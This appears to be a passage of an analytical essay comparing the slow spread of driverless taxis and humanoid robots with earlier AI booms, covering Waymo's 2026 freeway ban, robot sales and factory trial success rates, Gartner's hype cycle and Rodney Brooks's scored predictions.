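Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. Fortune put the figure at more than half a million in November 2026. Percentage growth has slowed, unless the latest number is well above half a million. Half a million rides a week is a little over 70,000 a day, about 7% of what Waymo had expected its Jaguar cars to provide by around 2022.

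Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune also reported, found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A moderate bias in the comparison would not reverse a difference that large.

Yet on 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101. The department called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also describes a viral clip of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that Waymo had already faced a restriction and taken corrective steps after similar incidents in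 May. That headline is misleading, because the order covered only California and Waymo chose to stop freeway rides elsewhere.

The ban is consistent with the crash figures, because a car can be safer than a human driver on average and still handle one kind of situation badly. Waymo said nobody was hurt, so these incidents would not count as injury crashes, however dangerous they were for the people working on the road.

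The pause also affected only part of the service. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, and its cars kept running on city streets. Still, it is striking that motorways were causing trouble 39 years after Dickmanns's van drove itself along one in 1987, although the van had an empty road with no roadworks or police.

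### Huang on self-driving cars

Eight months before the ban, Jensen Huang told Nvidia's developer conference that "the ChatGPT moment of self-driving cars has arrived". He gave a reason for this claim, unlike for his remarks about robots in general. According to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of the speech, he said that we now know cars can successfully drive themselves.

That is true of capability, but it was also true in 2020. The analogy fits better on access, because anyone in Waymo's service areas can order a ride with an app, without special knowledge. It fits worst on adoption, because even if each of half a million weekly rides carried a different person, ChatGPT would still have about 2,400 times as many weekly users.

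Huang then announced that BYD, Hyundai, Nissan and Geely would use Nvidia's robotaxi platform. He said they build 18 million cars a year, a figure that covers all their cars, not just those that will drive themselves. He also announced a partnership to put such self-driving cars on Uber's network in several cities. These agreements were still plans in March 2026, but they could matter a great deal in a few years, since Waymo's fleet is tiny by the standards of the car industry.

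Driverless taxis reached the public in one city in 2020 and have spread city by city since, much more slowly than ChatGPT spread in its first two months.

### Who buys humanoid robots

Unitree disclosed figures on its humanoid robots in the prospectus for its share listing in August 2026. It sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, more than 5,500 of them in 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Revenue grew from 393 million yuan in 2024 to 1.7 billion in 2025. The average price of a humanoid fell from 593,400 yuan (about $85,000) in 2023 to 167,600 yuan (about $25,000).

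This growth is real and very fast, but few of the robots went to factories. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports that research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue. If that share held for all of 2025 and other buyers paid similar prices, buyers outside research and education took about 1,450 robots that year, and some of those robots perform in shows or greet visitors. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, nearly all of them conventional machines such as arms bolted to the floor.

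Unitree's four-legged robots have more ordinary jobs. The company sold 33,294 of them over the same three years, and Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* describes power and oil companies using them to inspect substations, chemical parks and coal mines. Robots that walk around and look at things are evidently easier to sell than robots that handle them. Laboratories that buy humanoids, unlike these companies, want a machine to experiment on and don't mind if it fails.

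The American company Agility Robotics sells Digit, a humanoid that carries plastic totes in warehouses and factories. The company had net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, according to its filing with the American securities regulator, cited in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Agility has also announced a large order figure, which according to GeekWire comes from a single unnamed customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots and depends on Agility meeting certain milestones.

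Agility's Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours by the company's count, reported in Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*. That equals about a year's work for 32 full-time employees. The total is small for a company that has existed since 2015, but it shows that customers have kept the robots running well beyond a demonstration.

Tesla has promised more than any other company while reporting the least. In March 2025 Musk set a goal of at least 5,000 Optimus humanoids that year. Tesla later cut the goal to 2,000 and then dropped it, because staff had told Musk that the robots wouldn't be very useful until the company fixed their hands, according to Sun (2025), who cites The Information. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) still described progress on Optimus as "ahead of mass production". Asked on an earnings call when production would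 start, Musk replied that he needed to "inject some reality into the situation", as Wayt reports in *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call*. Given his record on robotaxis, this caution probably makes his next forecast more credible.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Humanoids have also begun to do real tasks on production lines, at least in trials. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. DeepMind had tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik in car plants in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets from a bin in the order the line needed them and put each into the right container. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

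DeepMind calls this a proof of concept. It did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line ran, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The number of attempts matters because one failure in 25 would leave a plausible range of 80% to 99.9% for the true success rate, while 40 failures in 1,000 would narrow it to about 95% to 97%.

The 96% also applies to only one task. In laboratory tests, the same model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, took down a hanging cup 75% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). These are large improvements, since the earlier model used for comparison never succeeded with the lid or the dustpan. DeepMind's previous release, from July, was similarly uneven. It unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one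 in only 36% of the time, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A company would naturally start a factory trial with one of the easier tasks.

### What 96% means on a working day

If a robot succeeds with probability p on each pick, then in n picks we should expect

failures = n × (1 − p)

A robot with a 96% success rate per pick fails on average 40 times in 1,000 picks, compared with once at 99.9%. If picks are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that n picks in a row succeed is pⁿ, which falls quickly when a job needs several parts. The table assumes 60 picks an hour.

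| Success per pick | Failures in 1,000 picks | Average time between failures | Ten-part kits with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 minutes | 65% |
| 96% | 40 | 25 minutes | 34% |
| 99% | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | about a week, day and night | 0.1% |

In a two-week trial in January 2026, Siemens used a wheeled robot from the London company Humanoid to move totes in its logistics operations (The Next Web, 2026). The robot moved 60 totes an hour for more than eight hours, with a success rate above 90%. At exactly 90%, it would fail up to 48 times in an eight-hour shift. Siemens said the robot had met all its targets, so a rate of about 90% was enough for a trial.

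Some readers quoted by 智东西 thought that on an assembly line, a robot's 4% failure rate mattered more than its 96% success rate. They are right if a missing bracket stops the line. But if a person can fix each failure in two minutes, a robot making 60 picks an hour at 96% needs about five minutes of help every hour, so one person could look after twelve robots. At 99.9%, one person could in theory look after 500. A mediocre robot may therefore be worth having where mistakes do little harm and somebody is nearby to fix them.

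Retrying helps even more. If the robot detects that it has dropped a bracket and tries again, it fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time. That would raise the success rate to 99.84% without a better grip. The calculation is optimistic, because a bracket that was hard to pick up once is likely to be hard again, and the robot may not detect the drop. A buyer should still ask how often a robot detects its own failures, a figure companies rarely publish.

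### Where the delays come from

Arizona is evidence that regulators were not the main cause of the long wait for driverless cars. The state had welcomed self-driving tests since 2015 with very few rules, but Waymo still took until 2020 to open a service there without drivers. Most of that delay must have come from the technology and from Waymo's own doubts about whether it was safe. The freeway ban also resulted from a problem with the technology. A regulator ordered it because the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo had tried to fix the problem.

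Proving safety takes time even when the technology is good. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. People caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer is

n = ln(20) / f = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

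where f is the number of deaths per mile. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need over twelve years. Waymo's 270 million miles are just short of this total, though the formula doesn't strictly apply to them, because fatal crashes have involved its cars. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. Injuries are much more common than deaths, which is why Waymo could show a difference in injury crashes earlier.

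Manufacture and support add further delays. Waymo doesn't build its own cars, and Jaguar has since stopped making the model that was supposed to provide a million trips a day. The cars also need depots, cleaners and people who can advise them remotely. Waymo's cars could handle dark traffic lights, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many reached them at once and sent requests for confirmation before crossing. The support system couldn't keep up with the requests, cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

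Manufacturing seems to be less of an obstacle for humanoids than one might expect. Unitree made more than 5,500 in a year, with a profit margin of nearly 60% according to eWeek. In Silicon UK's *Mercedes-Benz Trials Humanoid Robots From Apptronik*, Mercedes' production chief Joerg Burzer said that humanoids could become "very interesting" at a cost below $100,000. Unitree's average price is already a quarter of that, though a cheap research robot lacks much of what a factory needs. Tesla's trouble with hands is a design problem, which making more of them would not have solved.

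Technology is therefore the main cause of delay for humanoids at present, especially how reliably they can handle objects. Support will matter more as their handling improves. Siemens emphasises that a humanoid has to exchange data with production systems and coordinate with other vehicles on the factory floor, though it sells factory software and so has an interest in saying this. Somebody has to set this up at each site, just as Waymo has to prepare each city.

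### Are cars a fair comparison for factory robots?

Driverless cars suggest a wait of well over a decade for factory robots, but there are good reasons to expect a shorter wait for robots doing simple jobs.

The main reason is that most of the robots' failures don't hurt anyone, as Levine said of household robots. By the same formula that gave 275 million miles, a robot would need about 3,000 picks without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a thousand. At 60 picks an hour, that takes 50 hours. A company can run the test in a week, find out what went wrong, and run it again, whereas a carmaker needs years of driving to learn whether its cars kill fewer people. A factory can also fence off the robot and deliver every part in the same position, but nobody can control a public road that way for a car.

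The early starting date also makes progress on driverless cars look slow. Dickmanns used 1980s computers, and the teams of 2007 competed before neural networks became good at recognising images in 2012. Driverless cars took 33 years to reach a public service counting from Dickmanns's work, but about eight counting from 2012. A robot company today starts with much better methods and can borrow from language models.

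Some differences favour cars, though. Their engineers only had to automate driving, and cars themselves had been reliable for decades. A humanoid needs new hands and legs as well as a new way to control them. People also already paid for taxi rides when Waymo started offering them, while a humanoid that sorts brackets competes with conventional machines that can do many repetitive jobs faster. Once a factory has fenced off the robot and fixed the position of every part, it may not need a humanoid. A humanoid is worth its price mainly where tasks change often, and there a success rate on one task is weak evidence of how the robot will do on the next.

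Robots that work outside safety fences pose a safety problem similar to that of driverless cars. An ordinary industrial arm stops when someone cuts its power, but a legged robot falls over, possibly onto a person. Before legged robots could work among people, their developers would have to show that they rarely injure anyone. As with cars, collecting that evidence would take a long time because injuries would be rare.

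The history of driverless cars is a poor guide to when robots will pick brackets behind a fence, which could become routine within a few years. It is a much better guide to robots in homes and shops, where nobody controls the surroundings and a child may be standing in the way. Even there, it is more useful for predicting where robots will be deployed first than when. Waymo started in a sunny suburb with wide streets, and household robots will probably also start in the easiest homes.

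## Comparing the present with earlier AI booms

Driverless cars arrived years later than their makers promised. Many people conclude from such disappointments that because people overhyped AI before, they must be overhyping it now. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s, and he believed they were doing so again.

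This argument is also an analogy, since it draws conclusions about the present boom from past ones. It should be tested in the same way as "robots are at GPT-2", by asking what the booms have in common, whether the cause of the earlier failures is still present, and who picked the cases.

The choice of cases can weaken a sceptical argument as easily as an optimistic one. An essay from the Harvard Ash Center argues that presenting AI as inevitable follows an old pattern, seen with cars, railways, electricity and computers. All four came into wide use, so the comparison can't show that claims of inevitability are wrong, though it is a good reason to ask who profits from them.

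### The 1950s and 1960s

Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI and tracked down many old predictions in their original context to help a charitable funder decide how far to trust AI forecasts. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start designing better machines around 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he gave in 1962.

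Some of the most quoted predictions were less extreme than they sound. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the economic advantage in jobs that require them to handle rough surroundings flexibly. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got much else wrong. It described the robot Shakey as almost ready to explore the moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

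A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, taken near the height of the boom, is better evidence of what the field believed. Asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years and 32% said in 20 to 50 years, so most were too early. But the largest group, 42%, said it would take more than 50 years.

Funding fell in several places at different times. In 1966 an American advisory committee, ALPAC, reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to. The US government then stopped paying for translation research. A 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple neural networks could do, and funding for those disappeared too. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the British government, which then ended its support for AI research at all but two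 universities.

People call this period the first AI winter, but Muehlhauser found that historians disagree about it. One of them, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom times and says the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Translation, neural networks and British universities did go through a winter, though perhaps AI as a whole did not.

People also kept using the technology after research funding dried up. The US Air Force began translating Russian texts with a program called Systran in 1970, four years after the ALPAC report, and the European Commission bought it in 1976. The translations were rough, but many readers only needed the gist. Shakey's developers wrote A*, a method for finding the shortest path that programmers still use in route planning and video games.

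### Expert systems and Lisp machines

An expert system is a program that applies rules, which engineers usually write after interviewing specialists. The best-known commercial one, R1, also called XCON, worked out which parts each customer's order needed at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker. By 1986 it was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont used 100 expert systems, which together saved about $10 million a year.

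DuPont's systems were worth an average of $100,000 each, so XCON was worth about 400 times as much as a typical one. Anyone who judged expert systems by XCON would have expected far too much from the next hundred projects. The AI industry still grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

The promise of AI was narrower in the 1980s than in the 1960s. Investors mostly hoped for useful specialised programs, and Muehlhauser knows of only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Companies partly kept the 1980s promise, while the 1960s promise failed, so sceptics who list the two booms together are grouping different outcomes.

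AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984 because they worried that expectations had risen too high and wanted to prevent a collapse. They were right about the danger, but funding continued for about three more years, so an insider's warning is a poor guide to when a boom will end.

The collapse began in 1987 with the market for Lisp machines, the expensive computers that many expert systems ran on. These machines were built for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI, and lost their market largely because ordinary workstations could now run the same programs for less. Symbolics, the leading maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. But some companies kept using expert systems. DEC was still extending XCON in 1989, and banks and insurers still use software that applies written rules, though they no longer call it AI.

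Neural networks had a similar history in the 1990s. Few researchers worked on them by the end of the decade, yet a network developed at Bell Labs was reading millions of American cheques a day.

### Watson and deep learning

IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then promised that Watson would help doctors treat cancer. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and abandoned it without using it on patients. IBM bought health-data companies for roughly $4 billion, then sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

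Watson is probably the best precedent for people who distrust impressive demonstrations. Quiz questions have short answers that somebody has already written down, whereas a cancer patient's records are incomplete and partly contradictory, and doctors may disagree about the right treatment.

But Watson's failure overlapped with the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Deep learning took off after a 2012 image-recognition contest and led to the systems behind ChatGPT. These two AI booms had very different results in the same decade, so "AI" is too broad a category to have a single track record.

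Deep learning has also earned far more money than the earlier methods. Anthropic alone had revenue of about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up over 40% from the previous quarter, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年最重要的AI趋势* (2026).

| Boom | Main promise | Money | Real use | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI, 1956–73 | human-level machines within decades | governments cut translation research after 1966 and British AI after 1973 | little outside laboratories | rough translation, the A* method |
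| Expert systems, 1980–88 | programs that match specialists | from millions of dollars to billions | XCON saved $40 million a year | rule-based business software |
| IBM Watson, 2011–22 | help with treating cancer | about $4 billion on acquisitions | limited | health-data businesses under a new owner |
| Deep learning, since 2012 | at first image and speech recognition, later general assistants | $16.8 billion in one quarter at one company | over 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT | still under way |

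### Whether the same causes are at work

The methods of the 1960s worked on small, simplified problems but failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Danny Hillis, who joined MIT's AI laboratory in the 1970s, recalled that the simple demonstrations "turned out to be just that". Expert systems required people to write and maintain every rule, so each new use took nearly as much work as the last.

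Neither problem applies much to language models. They have improved fairly predictably with more data and computing power, and one model serves many uses. The sceptics' analogy fails on this point, as many optimistic ones do, because the cause of the earlier outcome is mostly missing.

The comparison works better for robots. Generalist's most reliable robots still needed hundreds of hours of practice on the specific job. Providing that practice for every new task is a lot like writing new rules for every expert system. If robots keep needing it, robotics could repeat the pattern of the 1980s, with a few very profitable uses and many marginal ones. The main evidence against this outcome comes from the robots that copied a task from one demonstration.

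A boom can also end for financial reasons even if the technology works. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) notes that British railway shares crashed in the 19th century and that 135 big internet companies failed after the crash of 2000. The railway companies still built their lines, and the fibre-optic cables laid before 2000 became the basis of today's internet. Likewise, AI shares could easily crash even if AI turns out to be useful.

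Two winters are also hardly enough to estimate how often AI booms end badly, and both involved the same field and some of the same people. The length of the present boom doesn't prove that it is different, since the first boom lasted 17 years and deep learning has gone only 14 without a general collapse in funding.

### Gartner's hype cycle

People who want a larger sample often turn to the hype cycle, a chart from the research firm Gartner. In Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), the firm describes five phases:

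1. In the Innovation Trigger, a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking.
2. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, use grows, but there is more hype than proof.
3. In the Trough of Disillusionment, early users report poor performance and low returns.
4. On the Slope of Enlightenment, organisations learn how to benefit from the technology.
5. On the Plateau of Productivity, it becomes mainstream.

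The vertical axis measures expectations, not use or revenue. The horizontal axis is time, which Gartner relates to the technology's proven value. To place a technology on the curve, Gartner looks at stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. These are reasonable signs of expectations, but all three could fall while a technology became more useful.

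Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about cryptocurrency, traces the hype cycle to a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick, which made the more modest observation that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful. Fosdick wanted to help readers tell which technologies would survive. Jackie Fenn of Gartner adapted his graph in 1995, and her curve rose again at the end. Gerard objects that people invoke the hype cycle during the trough, when they have no evidence that their favourite technology will recover.

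Even the curve's length is unclear, and estimates vary so widely that almost any delay fits. Gartner writes that a technology often takes three to five years to pass through it. Mark Raskino, who co-wrote Gartner's book on the subject, told The Irish Times that the cycle can last from 10 to 30 years.

### How many technologies follow the curve?

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010), Stanford researchers Steinert and Leifer examined how Gartner had treated 46 energy technologies on its charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them, tidal power, solar cells and a cleaner way of burning coal, they compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended basing it on a mathematical model. Three technologies are too few to show how often the curve is right, but the study shows that researchers can measure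 attention instead of estimating it.

The investor Michael Mullany did a broader review in 2016, covering all of Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts of emerging technologies since 1995 (Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016)). Techrecipe's *8 Lessons Learned from Analyzing Technology Advances in 20 Years* summarises his counts. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful had developed as predicted. More than 50 appeared in only one year, although a technology that needs at least three years to pass through the hype cycle should appear on several charts. About 20% disappeared without becoming mainstream. Some important technologies, such as the software that lets one server do the work of several, never appeared.

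The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come back. These two figures imply a third. If x is the share of technologies that enter the trough, and the other four in ten go on to complete the cycle, then

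x × 0.4 = 0.2, so x = 0.5

Out of 100 technologies, about 50 never enter the trough, 20 enter and recover, and 30 enter and stay there.

The two reviews disagree about individual cases. Techrecipe lists cloud computing and 3D printing among Mullany's few examples of technologies that followed the curve. The Economist says that cloud computing rose without a bust and that home 3D printers never recovered. Because the reviews interpret the same charts differently, the exact share of technologies that followed the curve is not very meaningful. It is somewhere between a few per cent and a fifth, and both reviews concluded that the full cycle is unusual.

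Only about two in five technologies recover from a fall in enthusiasm. This undermines both the optimists' claim that recovery naturally follows the trough and the sceptics' claim that such a fall is the end.

### Generative AI in the trough

Gartner judged in June 2024 that generative AI had passed the peak of the hype cycle and in most cases hadn't yet delivered the expected business value (404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*). By August 2025, Gartner had placed generative AI in the trough of disillusionment (BigDATAwire, 2025), while AI agents were among the fastest-advancing technologies on the chart (Gartner).

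According to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, agents reached the peak of the hype cycle in 2026. Only 17% of the organisations surveyed had deployed them, but more than 60% expected to within two years. Gartner's public summary of its 2026 AI chart gives no new position for generative AI. It reports that companies now worry less about what the models can do and more about reliability and return on investment (Gartner (2026)).

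Use of generative AI kept growing throughout. ChatGPT had six times as many weekly users in September 2026 as in August 2024, shortly after Gartner placed generative AI past the peak of its hype cycle. A technology whose use grows that much during the "trough" has not failed in the ordinary sense, so the label describes the mood of Gartner's clients.

Low returns and limited adoption had contributed to that mood, though. According to IBM figures cited by 虎嗅网, only 25% of AI projects delivered the return that executives had expected, and 16% had spread across a whole company. A Gartner survey found that 22% of organisations had extended AI across several business units or taken an AI-first approach to their work. Because people often pay for a tool before they learn to profit from it, Anthropic can have high revenue for a while even as its customers get low returns, but this can't continue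 indefinitely.

The trough figures can serve as a starting estimate, to be adjusted using what is known about the present case. At a recovery rate of 40%, the odds of recovery are 2 to 3. Suppose fast growth in users during the trough is five times as common among technologies that recover as among those that don't. For a technology with such growth, the odds become 10 to 3, a probability of about 77%. The factor of five is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it.

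Some sceptical claims from 2024 can already be checked. In September of that year, Hiltzik (2024) wrote in *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* that companies had found AI's usefulness "elusive". The share of American workers using generative AI for their jobs then rose by more than a third in under two years. IBM's figures suggest that Hiltzik was more accurate about company-wide projects than about individual workers. The Economist reported in August 2024 that only 5.1% of American firms used AI to produce goods and services, and that roughly the same share planned to do so in the coming months. By mid-2026 the share using AI was about four times as high. A broader survey question explains only part of that increase.

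Gartner predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. Even if this sceptical forecast is right, the use of agents could still grow a lot, because most of the projects could survive.

### When experts expected human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" looked for patterns in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. These predictions probably reflect what forecasters felt comfortable predicting more than what was happening in AI research.

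The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and people still quote this to dismiss AI forecasts altogether. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering doesn't depend on separating experts from other people.

The collection is also limited because contractors for an institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI assembled it from the forecasts of people they knew how to find. Muehlhauser sorted a later version with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from the collection.

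Recent forecasts may still be wrong, but they no longer fit the pattern of experts always saying "twenty years", so that pattern is no longer a reason to doubt them. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in about a year, and they have moved their dates earlier, whereas Good moved his later as time passed.

Muehlhauser also found good scepticism in a 1965 report on AI that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation. Most researchers ignored or misrepresented Dreyfus, and Muehlhauser expected to side with them, but after reading the report he judged Dreyfus largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus had examined the methods of the day and explained why they would not lead to general intelligence. He sometimes overstated this as a limit on digital computers in general, a claim that now looks wrong.

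### Overestimates and underestimates

Brooks's 2017 article lists seven errors that people make when predicting AI. They misjudge the short and the long run, treat future technology as magic without limits, and assume that a machine that does one task has the other abilities of a person who does it. Words such as "learning", which cover many different things, mislead them. People also extend exponential trends too far, imagine one new invention in an otherwise unchanged world, and expect deployment to be quick.

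His example of a failed trend is iPod storage, which grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007 for $400 or less. Doubling every year from there would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Storage stopped growing at that pace because people already had room for all their music and photos. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), Brooks applied four of the errors to current technologies. He blamed the hype about generative AI on magical thinking and on confusing performance with competence, and the hype about humanoids on assuming exponential progress and expecting fast deployment.

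The first error on the list is to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, a tendency known as Amara's law after the forecaster Roy Amara. Brooks illustrates it with GPS. The American military started launching the satellites in 1978, nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s, and first used it for its intended purpose in 1991. GPS now helps run farms, aircraft and electricity grids.

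Amara's law can be written more exactly. If E(t) is the effect people expected t years after a technology appeared and A(t) is the actual effect, the law claims that

E(t) > A(t) for t < T, and E(t) < A(t) for t > T

It doesn't specify T, so one can always say that a disappointing technology's long run hasn't begun. It also fails for technologies that never recover from early disappointment. ChatGPT is a different kind of exception, because even people at OpenAI underestimated how popular it would be in its first weeks.

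Brooks uses six of his seven errors to explain why people expect AI too soon, and only the other, Amara's law, is a warning against expecting too little. But most of the six can also lead people to expect too little. Someone who sees a model fail at an easy task may conclude that it can't do harder ones, which again assumes that its abilities go together as a person's do. Trends can also continue for longer than a sceptic expects.

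Brooks made that last mistake himself. In 2017 he wrote that the success of deep learning was "an isolated event". In January 2023 he thought that large language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off (Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones* (2023)). Large language models are deep learning systems, and within four years ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users.

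Mathematics provides even clearer examples. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes the result and says the exponent was formalised in the proof checker Lean. The exponent measures how quickly the work grows as the matrices, or tables of numbers, get larger. Decades of human effort had lowered the best known upper bound only from 3 to about 2.37. People who expected language models to find a niche did not expect results like these.

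Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program can check a proof and a failed attempt does no damage. AI's results in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that robots will soon be good at manual work, though they are strong evidence against the general rule that AI disappoints.

### How Brooks scored his own predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that they "held up pretty well" and were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought them very pessimistic. He also calls the present hype about AI and robots the craziest of his fifty years in the field.

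In July, Brooks reviewed the list again in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). He scored seven more predictions before their dates arrived, all as accurate or too optimistic, and left 19 open. For example, he had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026, and he saw no way for it to go from ten to 50 in a single year.

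The wording of Brooks's predictions helps his score. He marked 36 dates "no earlier than" and only ten "by", and he marked six more predictions "not in my lifetime". A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the thing arrives too soon, so it counts as correct even if the thing never arrives. For example, Brooks predicted that robots able to help elderly people wash and get out of bed would not come before 2028. He counts this as correct, although he admits that he was far too optimistic about research funding and now expects such robots much later.

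Still, these predictions were meaningful in 2018. Several companies were promising robotaxis within a year or two, and he was right to disagree with them.

Two of his judgments are generous. In one, he counts language models as a hit for his prediction that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, though he admits he had no idea what that thing would be. But language models are built from deep neural networks, as he explains in the same scorecard, so a stricter judge would call the prediction a miss.

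The other concerns driverless taxis. Brooks had predicted that before 2032 no such service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. Waymo already lets them do that within its service areas. Brooks argues that promoters had promised cars that drive themselves, whereas Waymo's staff advise the cars remotely and gig workers come to close doors that passengers leave open. He wants credit when a technology arrives in a weaker form than its promoters described. A passenger in 2018 would probably have called Waymo's service driverless, though his complaint about the promoters is fair.

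Brooks's remaining robot predictions will be a better test. He predicted that no lab would demonstrate a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026, and that no such robot would become a product before 2030. In July he wrote that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets. Two months later Figure published results from 30 real homes. These partly address his objection, but his test also includes steps and narrow gaps between furniture.

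He has since also predicted that the dexterity of robots in regular use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He gives no threshold for "pathetic", but Holson's household tasks could provide one if a robot had to do them in an unfamiliar home, at human speed and without practising each task first.

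## What analogies do to the people who hear them

Brooks scores predictions by whether they come true. But a prediction can have effects long before anyone can score it, because people who believe it may invest money, change jobs or pass laws. Does hearing that robots are at their GPT-2 moment change what people expect, or do people mostly pick comparisons that fit what they already think?

Surveys can't settle whether analogies change people's attitudes to AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year, and the metaphors predicted how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it. But a person who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief. To tell whether an analogy shapes an attitude or only expresses it, researchers have to randomly assign different analogies to similar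 people.

### Reminders of past wars

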